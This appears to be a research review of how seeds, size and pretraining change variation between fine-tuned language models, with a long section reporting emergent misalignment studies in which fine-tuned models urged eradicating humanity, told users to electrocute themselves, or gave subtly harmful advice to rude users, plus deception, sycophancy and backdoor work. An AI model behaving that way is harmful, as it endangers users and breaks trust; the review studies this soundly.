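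Failed answers may also account for much of the swing in the Greek reasoning study, in which one of three runs scored about 7.5 points below the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made these runs with a version of Qwen that has 36 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion of them for any one token. (Such a model is called a mixture of experts, because it sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks.) The three runs differed in more than their average:

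| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

If the average weights mathematics, commonsense and logic equally, the difference in logic scores accounts for almost all of the gap between the first two runs. The lower-scoring run also failed to use the requested answer format far more often, so its score may reflect worse reasoning or answers that the scoring program misread.

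Other behaviour hardly changed. All three copies reasoned in Greek when asked in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. Changing the seed can therefore disrupt one learned behaviour and leave another intact. However, the rate of Greek reasoning was at its ceiling, so it had almost no room to vary.

The benchmark falls between the two categories of data. It covers the same broad subjects as the training set, but its questions come from different collections and weren't designed to expose a shortcut. Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied the seed on only this model, so their study can't show an effect of size. They give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation, and they leave open whether routing tokens between subnetworks makes training more sensitive to the seed.

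### T5 at three sizes

T5 offers a better test of size because Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) repeated both its pretraining and its fine-tuning. In *Helping or Herding?*, they pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 models for each size and task.

They trained most of these copies as reward models, which score possible answers by how much people would like them. Developers use such scores to train chat models or to choose between their answers. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted probability that people prefer A is

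1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Fine-tuning raises this probability for the answers that human raters chose. Two of the tasks used preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. In the third task, the models learned natural language inference so that they could check whether a summary was faithful to its source. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of in-distribution accuracy.

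| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8%, 0.3 points | 66.7%, 0.7 points | 86.7%, 0.9 points |
| 770 million | 69.3%, 0.7 points | 68.5%, 0.4 points | 88.3%, 1.2 points |
| 3 billion | 71.4%, 0.8 points | 69.2%, 0.6 points | 91.3%, 0.5 points |

Accuracy rose with model size on every task, but the spread between runs did not change consistently. It rose on the Reddit summaries, fell and then rose on the assistant replies, and rose and then fell on faithfulness. If the 25 runs were independent, a ratio of about 1.5 between two spreads would be significant. But the runs come from only five pretrained copies, and if copies matter more than fine-tuning seeds, the threshold could be as high as 3.1. The largest change in the table is a factor of 2.7, so the evidence that size affects the spread is weak.

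To test the reward models on new data, Eisenstein and colleagues used a language model to generate several answers to each prompt, picked the best with one reward model, and scored that answer with the others. The test was out-of-distribution because these answers came from a different source than those in the preference data.

The reward model that picked an answer scored it higher than the other reward models did. Part of this gap would appear on any data, because picking the highest score favours answers that the model overrates. But at all three sizes, the gap also depended on pretraining: models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy as the one that picked the answer scored it fairly high, while models from other copies scored it significantly lower. When two reward models from different pretrained copies chose among 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time at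 every size.

Averaging the scores of several reward models improves the choice of answers only if the models make different mistakes. In a further experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the chosen Reddit summary to an ordinary one. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the figure was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with the average of five from different pretrained copies. So at this size, changing the fine-tuning seed did lead to different mistakes, but changing the pretraining seed led to more.

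When the researchers trained a language model to earn high scores from one reward model, its summaries became less like those in the preference data, and the reward models agreed less about how to rank them.

Some mistakes didn't depend on either seed. When an assistant was trained for helpfulness, the share of its replies formatted as lists rose to about 50% under three of the five reward models, and also under the average of all five. In the human preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were formatted this way. As with BERT's failure on passive sentences, the runs were consistent because they made the same error.

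These experiments compare three model sizes but don't measure the spread of accuracy on a diagnostic set. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave T5 a task closer to HANS. They fine-tuned the base model to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fit two rules equally well: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", where the correct question begins with "Has" but the second, simpler rule produces "Hasn't".

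T5 formed essentially all in-distribution questions correctly and chose the right auxiliary in 87% of the unfamiliar ones. On a similar task, turning active sentences into passive ones, it chose the right noun essentially every time. Small models without pretraining chose correctly in 4% to 11% of the English test sentences, so pretraining greatly improved the average.

Mueller and colleagues tested one size of T5 and didn't report how much its results varied across seeds. Every run may have scored close to T5's 87% on questions, or a few runs may have preferred the simpler rule. Zhao and colleagues found that runs divided in this way on the same kind of task, although their models had no pretraining. Neither T5 study used HANS, so their results can't be compared directly with those from the 100 copies of BERT.

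### Text generators up to 30 billion parameters on HANS

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested larger models on HANS itself. They fine-tuned seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They added a question mark to each sentence pair and trained the model to answer "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise, so they needed no new classifier. Each run used 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, and they tested the resulting model on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

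Each model size had ten runs, each with a different set of 16 examples. The seed therefore changed which examples the model trained on as well as their order, which probably makes runs differ more than an ordinary change of seed would.

The average changed little up to 2.7 billion parameters, where it was at most 3 points above the smallest model's. The three largest models, with 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, averaged about 12, 14 and 9 points above the smallest after training on RTE, and about 10, 11 and 7 points above it after training on MNLI. The smallest model scored about 50% after training on MNLI, the same as it would by always giving one answer, so even the largest models averaged only around 60%.

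Runs that average 60% can still differ widely. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the individual runs and described the variation as high, but gave no standard deviations. Their results are consistent with a transition range that begins at about 7 billion parameters for this amount of training data, with smaller models failing in every run and larger ones succeeding in some.

When training stops also matters. The averages above use the saved version from each run that did best on in-distribution data. When Mosbach and colleagues instead chose the version that did best on HANS, smaller models could do well too. Seven of the ten runs at 2.7 billion parameters then scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE. Many of these runs had therefore learned something that worked on HANS at some point in training, but their in-distribution scores didn't show when.

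In some runs, accuracy on HANS shifted sharply after about 75 training steps. Choosing checkpoints by their HANS scores had hardly reduced the spread between copies of BERT-base, so stopping at an unlucky step may be a bigger problem when a large model learns from very few examples. Detecting the problem takes few test examples. For the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 randomly chosen HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full test, as one would expect when answers to different examples change together.

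More training data helped the larger models generalise to HANS. The smallest models improved on in-distribution data, but their HANS scores stayed low even with 128 examples. Size also helped in Pythia, another family of text generators. After training on 16 RTE examples, the 12-billion-parameter model averaged about 9 points higher on HANS than the 410-million-parameter one.

### A speech model with stable and unstable scores

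The clearest recent case of runs that match on familiar data but differ elsewhere comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which connects an audio encoder to a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They started every run from the released weights, including the LoRA matrices, so the seed couldn't affect the starting values. They trained on 460 hours of clear speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

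They compared six seeds by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. On new in-distribution recordings from LibriSpeech, the best and worst runs were 0.04 percentage points apart. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they were 8.57 points apart. Choosing the run with the best LibriSpeech score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on Common Voice.

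Harder audio explains only part of this variation. The standard deviation was 1.1% of the average error rate on clear LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. None of the six scores was a statistically significant outlier, so the range doesn't seem to come from one failed run.

Because the starting values were fixed, the seed could affect only data order and dropout. Ginjala and colleagues retrained four of the runs without dropout and measured performance gaps between groups of speakers. The standard deviation across seeds was still 78% of its original value for the gap between ethnic groups, and over 90% for three other measures. Data order is therefore probably the main cause, although small differences in the order in which graphics processors add numbers could contribute. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate, the rate varied by 4.68 points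 between seeds. The 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

They repeated the experiment with three seeds on a version with 8 billion parameters. Scores still varied far more on Common Voice, where the range was 2.66 points, than on LibriSpeech, where it was 0.06. The smaller model's range on Common Voice was 8.57 points, but that was over six runs, which usually cover a wider range than three. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 2.5 standard deviations with six runs and 1.7 with three. The two Common Voice ranges then correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3.4 and 1.6 points, so the larger model's spread may be about half as big. With so few runs, one standard deviation would have to be about six times the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

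More training data did not always make the models more consistent across seeds. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech increased the variation between seeds in how the models treated different groups of speakers, and so did training for three passes instead of one. Adding harder recordings, for a total of 960 hours, reduced the variation. A comparison that held the number of recordings fixed also suggested that variety helps, but six runs were too few to confirm it. McCoy and colleagues had also proposed more varied training data as a remedy for BERT.

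## Does the seed still decide which values or persona a large model picks up?

Tasks involving sentence pairs, cheques and speech recordings have correct answers, and better models tend to converge on them. But fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves more generally, such as the advice it gives or the goals it states.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data starts to behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to supply insecure code without mentioning the flaws. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that roughly 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. Some of them advocated eradicating humanity or told users to electrocute themselves, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues,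 Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). That paper also reports that the training data can look innocuous. For example, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) used facts that hint at a particular persona.

The test is out-of-distribution because the training data contain only coding requests, while the test questions are about what the model would do as ruler of the world or how it would help a bored user. A model could fit the data by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming harmful in general, so the data don't determine how it will answer these questions.

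Unlike HANS, the test has no accuracy ceiling. Even badly affected models usually give harmful answers only a minority of the time, so capable models still have room to vary. The test does have a floor, which limits variation among copies that almost never give harmful answers.

Chance also affects a model's answers, because researchers usually sample them at random from the model's probabilities. The same copy can therefore give a harmless reply to a question and a harmful one when asked again. For this reason, researchers compare copies by average score or by the share of harmful answers, and seldom by per-example disagreement.

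### Twelve open models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. For each of two seeds, they used LoRA to train one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

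Their measure is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. This removes the damage that fine-tuning on code might do whether or not the code is secure. A positive figure means the insecure copy was more misaligned, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed | Gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06* | +4.42* | 1.36 |
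| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 | +2.29* | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02* | +1.21* | 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | +0.11 | +0.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 | +2.06* | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33 | −0.37* | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 | +1.00* | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | +0.29 | +0.24 | 0.05 |
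| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | +0.22 | +0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | +0.07 | no result | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | +0.28 | 0.56 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned on both seeds. Three models did so on one seed: Qwen3-30B-Base, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. None of the others did on either seed, although Llama-3.1-8B had only one result. (The significant −0.37 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is in the other direction, since the insecure copy was the better aligned one.)

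The spread between seeds seems to rise and then fall as models get larger. The smallest models never show the effect, some models with 30 billion parameters or more show it on one of the two seeds, and the only models that show it on both have more than 200 billion. In the two-group model, this would mean that the share of runs that generalise harmfully rises from near 0 towards 1.

The sizes of the gaps between seeds fit this much less well. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest gap, at 1.36 points, but counts as consistent because both seeds show a significant effect. Its gap is larger than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. So even if both copies of a large model become misaligned, one can be much worse than the other.

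Statistical significance is also a poor way to sort the runs into those with an effect and those without. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's first seed counts as having no effect, even though its difference of 1.34 is larger than the 1.02 that counts as an effect for Qwen3-235B. Llama-3.1-70B's first seed just missed the threshold (p = 0.051).

The p-values allow a rough check on whether the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, they imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89 points for the two results. The gap between the seeds then has a standard error of √(1.06² + 0.89²) = 1.38 points, so a gap of 0.95 could easily be noise. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the gap is 0.70 and its standard error is only about 0.25. The evidence for a seed effect is therefore stronger for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected, than for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which counts as inconsistent. With eleven models to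 compare, though, chance alone would produce at least one gap that large relative to its standard error about one time in twenty.

### How little two seeds can prove

If a share q of a model's runs would show the effect, the probability that two runs both show it is q². At the 95% level, two positive results out of two are therefore compatible with a q as low as 22%, and two negative results with a q as high as 78%.

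These counts could arise even if every model were equally likely to show the effect. The eleven models with two results had 7 positive runs out of 22, or 32%. If each model had a 32% chance on each seed, we would expect about one to show the effect on both seeds, five on one seed and five on neither. The actual numbers were two, three and six. The evidence that size matters comes instead from which models showed the effect.

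The pattern also changes with the test. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same copies TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. The insecure copies of Llama-3.1-8B were significantly less truthful than the secure ones on both seeds, while Qwen3-235B showed the effect on only one. Results differed between seeds for five models, which ranged from 8 to 235 billion parameters. If there is a transition range, it differs between truthfulness and general misalignment.

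The answer also depends on when training stops. The runs lasted about 40 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version of each insecure copy that was not yet significantly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other, so stopping both runs at step 24 would have made this model look inconsistent too. In the three models that split, the affected copy became misaligned only after step 28, 32 or 36. The other copy might also have become misaligned with more training, in which case the seed changed only when misalignment appeared.

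### Five seeds at 32 billion parameters

Drake and Eberstadt ran more seeds on a single model, using LoRA to train five copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. They then sampled 800 answers to eight general questions from each copy. The first copy gave misaligned answers 4.75% of the time, and the next three averaged about 4.5%. The fifth gave one misaligned answer in 800, or about 0.1%, which was no more than a copy trained on secure code.

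This is much better evidence than a single split between two seeds, but one exception in five still leaves the true share of unaffected runs almost unknown. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved in the direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. The exceptional copy had moved 6.6 units, compared with an average of 7.9 for all five copies and 2.0 for its secure counterpart. It had therefore changed internally, and the five copies were more alike in their internal activity than in their answers.

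The training method mattered more than the seed. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on the same data but updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, all five copies gave misaligned answers at most 0.75% of the time. But full fine-tuning isn't always safe. A copy trained this way on bad medical advice, whose harm is explicit, gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

They also trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with LoRA on insecure code. Misalignment stayed at or below about 2% in both, whatever the size of the LoRA matrices. The effect may therefore begin between 14 and 32 billion parameters in this family, but the smaller models had only one seed each, and a single run could easily miss misalignment that appears only with some seeds.

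The effect at 32 billion parameters would be hard to detect on Schreiber and Goldstein's scale. If the scores of 4% of completions dropped by eight points out of ten, the average would fall by about 0.3, roughly one standard error for their 30-billion-parameter instruct model. Some of the models they classed as unaffected may therefore have been weakly affected.

The seed can also affect whether later training strengthens a persona. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) fine-tuned a model to have a trait such as hopelessness, then trained a series of further models, each on text generated by the one before. The trait grew in only a few series, which the paper then repeated. When the repeats kept the first fine-tuned model and changed only the later seeds, the trait grew again in 25.3% of them. When they also retrained the first model with a new seed, the trait grew in 0.6%, so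 the growth had depended largely on the particular first model.

### Does misalignment increase with size?

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment (p = 0.012) across their 12 open models and GPT-4o, whose size they put at 200 billion parameters based on an outside estimate. They averaged each model's seeds first, so the correlation is between size and mean misalignment, not the spread across seeds. They also warn that the correlation depends on the models above 200 billion parameters, and that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone might account for it.

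The correlation rose to 0.90 when they trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned this time, probably in part because the test also includes questions about harm and safety. With this data, size affected only how strong the misalignment was.

Other large models have also become misaligned after fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained one copy each of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on insecure code. The models' average alignment scores fell from about 90 to between 42 and 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. Copies trained on secure code showed a much smaller drop or none. Qwen3-235B became misaligned in this run and in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's, which used different seeds.

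Below 200 billion parameters, the results conflict. In *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Dickson tested models from 1 to 32 billion parameters and found the opposite trend: larger models were less misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment in these models (p = 0.07). They point out that misalignment was rare in all of them, which would be expected if the effect becomes consistent only above some threshold. When misalignment is this rare, small differences between models could produce a trend in either direction.

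Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets each and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. The average score was 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model and 0.306 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 32-billion-parameter one (0.236 against 0.197).

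The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, had the lowest scores, 0.079 and 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen scored low because of its unusual architecture, since their LoRA setup left much of the network unchanged. They used only one seed for each of the 104 combinations, so any one score could have come from an unusual run. They also used no models above 70 billion parameters, so the proposed threshold at 200 billion remains untested.

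*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that misalignment rose steadily with size even among six small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) trained repeatedly on their own output. Whether size affects misalignment below 200 billion parameters therefore seems to depend on the training method and data. None of these comparisons shows whether size changes the spread across seeds.

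### Learning schedules and surface features

If the outcome depended on which valley of the loss surface a run ends in, changing the path of training should sometimes produce a harmless model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules raised the learning rate repeatedly, which can push a run out of one valley and into another.

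They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other, and recorded the largest such difference in alignment. This difference shrank steadily as they tested on more questions, as it would if it were noise. They found no run that had learned the financial data well and stayed clearly better aligned than runs with similar or higher loss.

This suggests that misalignment follows from how well a model learns the data and depends little on chance. But Zhang and colleagues varied schedules, not seeds, on one model. Their data were also openly harmful, whereas Drake and Eberstadt's copies split after training on insecure code. Runs may diverge mainly when the training data are only weakly linked to general harm.

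In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show how easily other features of the data can change the result. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples were enough to restore the model's alignment, and the second round of bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again.

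The format of the data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. Choices that researchers might not think to report can therefore change results as much as the seed does, so we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing a model from one study with a larger one from another. A difference between two seeds in the same study is easier to interpret because both use the same data.

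### Agreement on a harmful generalisation

On HANS, the weakest models failed consistently, but emergent misalignment can reverse this pattern. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the smallest models consistently stayed harmless, as far as the test could detect, while both copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 became harmful. If larger models do become more consistent here, they may be converging on the harmful behaviour that developers want to avoid.

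Different models can also generalise harmful data in much the same way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one subject and tested them on others. They plotted the rate of unsafe answers on the new subject against the rate on the training subject, after rescaling both with Φ⁻¹, the transformation used earlier for accuracy. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, a single line fitted all five (R² = 0.97). Changing the learning rate, training length or regularisation strength mostly moved a model along the line.

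Copies that learned the unsafe medical advice equally well would therefore be about equally unsafe on home repairs. One exception was OLMo-3-7B when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine. Its line had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The line was generally less accurate for a model left out of the fit (median R² = 0.67) than for those included.

The original model also partly determines which questions bring out harmful answers after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test question and the training questions in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to test questions that were closer to the training questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and data. Copies fine-tuned with different seeds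 start from the same original model, so they should tend to give harmful answers to similar questions, even if some do so more often.

Runs can agree just as closely on when to behave well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, using four seeds. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. On average, the fine-tuned models did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users. With polite users the average was zero, so none of the four models can have given harmful advice there. A test using only polite conversations would therefore have made the models look both consistent and safe.

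Models with equal rates of misalignment can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. The models in each pair differed in underlying model or training data, not just in seed, so models that differ only in seed would probably be more alike. But the comparison shows that two seeds with the same overall rate need not produce the same persona.

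## Why would size or pretraining change how much runs differ?

Better pretraining made fine-tuned copies of a model more alike on some HANS sentence types and less alike on others, while larger size had no consistent effect. An explanation therefore has to allow for changes in both directions. The main candidates are how easily fine-tuning can use a feature, how much fine-tuning has to change the model, the network's width, and the shape of the loss surface.

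### Which feature is easier to use

A pretrained model converts each sentence into a set of internal values, called a representation, and fine-tuning trains the model to derive an answer from them. Some features, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not", are easy to extract from the representation, while others, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, take more training. If a shortcut is much easier to extract than the intended feature, the model can fit the training data with the shortcut before it learns to use the intended feature.

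Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this idea on pairs of features. In each pair, the intended feature always predicts the label, while the shortcut usually accompanies it in training. They measured how hard each feature is to extract by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to send the feature's values to someone who already has the inputs and the model. To estimate it, they trained a classifier on larger and larger blocks of data and added up its errors, in bits, on each new block. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. They then compared the two features:

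relative extractability = MDL of the shortcut / MDL of the intended feature

A value above 1 means that the intended feature is the easier one.

The first experiments used small networks, trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy as the shortcut, the networks learned it even if only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the shortcut, the networks kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

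Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of English sentences to test pretrained models, each with an intended feature and a shortcut. In one, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. They varied the share of examples that contradicted the shortcut from 0% to 50% and recorded the smallest share at which each model became almost perfect. The easier the intended feature was relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share was. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was clearly easier, models learned it with no contradicting examples.

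This could explain why BERT relies on word overlap. According to Lovering and colleagues, other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. So BERT has the information it needs for the swapped sentences in HANS, but word overlap is probably easier to extract. Ease of extraction could also explain why Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa models needed fewer contradicting examples after more pretraining.

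If either the shortcut or the intended feature is much easier than the other, nearly every run should learn the easier one. Small differences in data order would matter most when the two are about equally easy. The spread between runs should therefore rise and then fall as pretraining makes the intended feature easier. Lovering and colleagues used three seeds per setting and did not analyse the spread, so their results don't test this. They also say they have not shown that extractability is the cause.

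Similar preferences appear in other kinds of training. In an experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, described in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), two image features predicted the label equally well, and the networks usually favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to reinforcement learning.

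But pretraining can also make shortcuts easier to extract, so it doesn't always favour the intended feature. In *Think Twice* (2023), a study of question answering, models with more parameters and pretraining data generally relied less on shortcuts, but RoBERTa-large was an exception for one shortcut. The study suggests that more pretraining might lead a model to solve an easier version of the task, such as looking for any name that could be an answer. If pretraining makes the shortcut and the intended feature easier to extract by the same factor, their relative extractability stays the same, so the share of runs that learn the shortcut shouldn't change.

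### How much fine-tuning has to change

If a model's representation already suits the task, it may need little change, so the fine-tuning seed would have less to influence. Yang and Park studied this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using 278 copies of a small six-layer transformer pretrained with different seeds. The pretraining text contained statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Cities were identified only by codes, so a model had to infer each city's location from the statements.

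They then fine-tuned the models to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two regions, so a model could answer them only if its representation placed both regions on one map. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

The 278 models had nearly the same pretraining loss, and their median in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%. Their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Always giving the most common angle would score 10%. Yang and Park count anything up to 20.5% as a failure to generalise, and 216 of the models failed by that standard.

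To measure the effect of the fine-tuning seed, they fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, changing only the order of the data.

| Level in an earlier run | Lowest | Median | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong (40% or more) | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% | 11 points |
| Strong (30% to 40%) | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% | 4 points |
| Borderline (20.5% to 30%) | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% | 18 points |
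| Borderline | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 17 points |
| Borderline | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% | 21 points |
| Weak (20.5% or less) | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 5 points |
| Weak | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% | 3 points |

Across seeds, the strong models stayed above the 20.5% line and the weak ones below it, while only the borderline models crossed it. The weak models had little room to vary because they were at the floor, but the strong models were far below the ceiling. The second model, with a median of 34%, had more room to vary than any borderline model, yet its range was less than a quarter of theirs.

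Yang and Park may have exaggerated this contrast by assigning each model's level from a single earlier run. An unstable model that usually fails could count as borderline because that run went well. The third borderline model, with a median of 12.9%, looks like such a case. But the fine-tuning seed also mattered less than the pretrained model in a random sample of 43 models with ten runs each. The standard deviation was 2.1 points between runs of the same model and 3.6 points between models.

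Models whose weights moved further during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse (r = −0.40). In the first five layers, weights moved 5% to 15% less in models that generalised well than in typical models, while movement in the last layer was similar for all. The correlation accounts for only 16% of the variance. It is also a correlation across different pretrained models, so it doesn't show that copies of one model generalise better when their weights move less.

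Yang and Park have stronger evidence that the representation matters, because they changed it directly. They trained two weak models to match a very strong model's internal activity in the fifth layer, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from below 10% to 28% for one model and 27% for the other. Training the weak models to match the strong model's outputs instead gave no improvement. In Pythia-160M, a real language model, the method raised accuracy on questions that combine two facts from 22% to 40%. A control that kept the model close to its own original representation reached 26%.

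All 278 models had the same size and the same amount of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how either affects the spread. But Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached a certain loss. The results correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with those from the end of pretraining, so further pretraining mostly preserved the differences between models. Pretraining loss also predicted poorly which models would generalise. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were strong or very strong.

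If a larger or better-pretrained model is more likely to be strong, its fine-tuned copies should be more alike. But improving a weak model to a borderline one would make its copies less alike, so this mechanism also predicts that differences between copies grow before they shrink as models improve.

### Random differences in wide networks

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer, and random differences between units tend to cancel in a wide one. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose output for an input x is the average of their contributions:

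f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Here wᵢ and aᵢ are the weights into and out of unit i, both initialised randomly, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. If the contributions are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/N. The standard deviation across runs is then σ/√N, so a network four times as wide would vary half as much.

In a wide network, the units stay nearly independent during training, so the variance between runs still shrinks roughly as 1/N. The units all adjust to the same error, which could make them depend on one another. But that error depends on the network's average output, which differs less between runs as the network widens.

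*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) connects this variance to test error. It treats a run's output as the average output of all runs plus a random deviation. Because the deviations average to zero, their linear effects on the error cancel, and the remaining effect grows with their square. The extra error from randomness should therefore also shrink as 1/N. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) used 20 initialisations per setting and found that the variance fell as 1/N, both in networks whose internal features changed during training and in those whose features barely changed.

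Width could also make runs agree on a diagnostic set. Suppose a model gives the intended answer when its score exceeds the shortcut answer's score, and the margin between them is normally distributed across runs, with mean m and standard deviation σ/√N. The share of runs that give the wrong answer is then

Φ(−m√N / σ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. If 31% of runs are wrong at one width, 16% would be wrong at four times that width and 2% at sixteen times. But if m is negative, the same formula takes the share of wrong answers towards 100%. Width alone would make runs more consistent without making them right.

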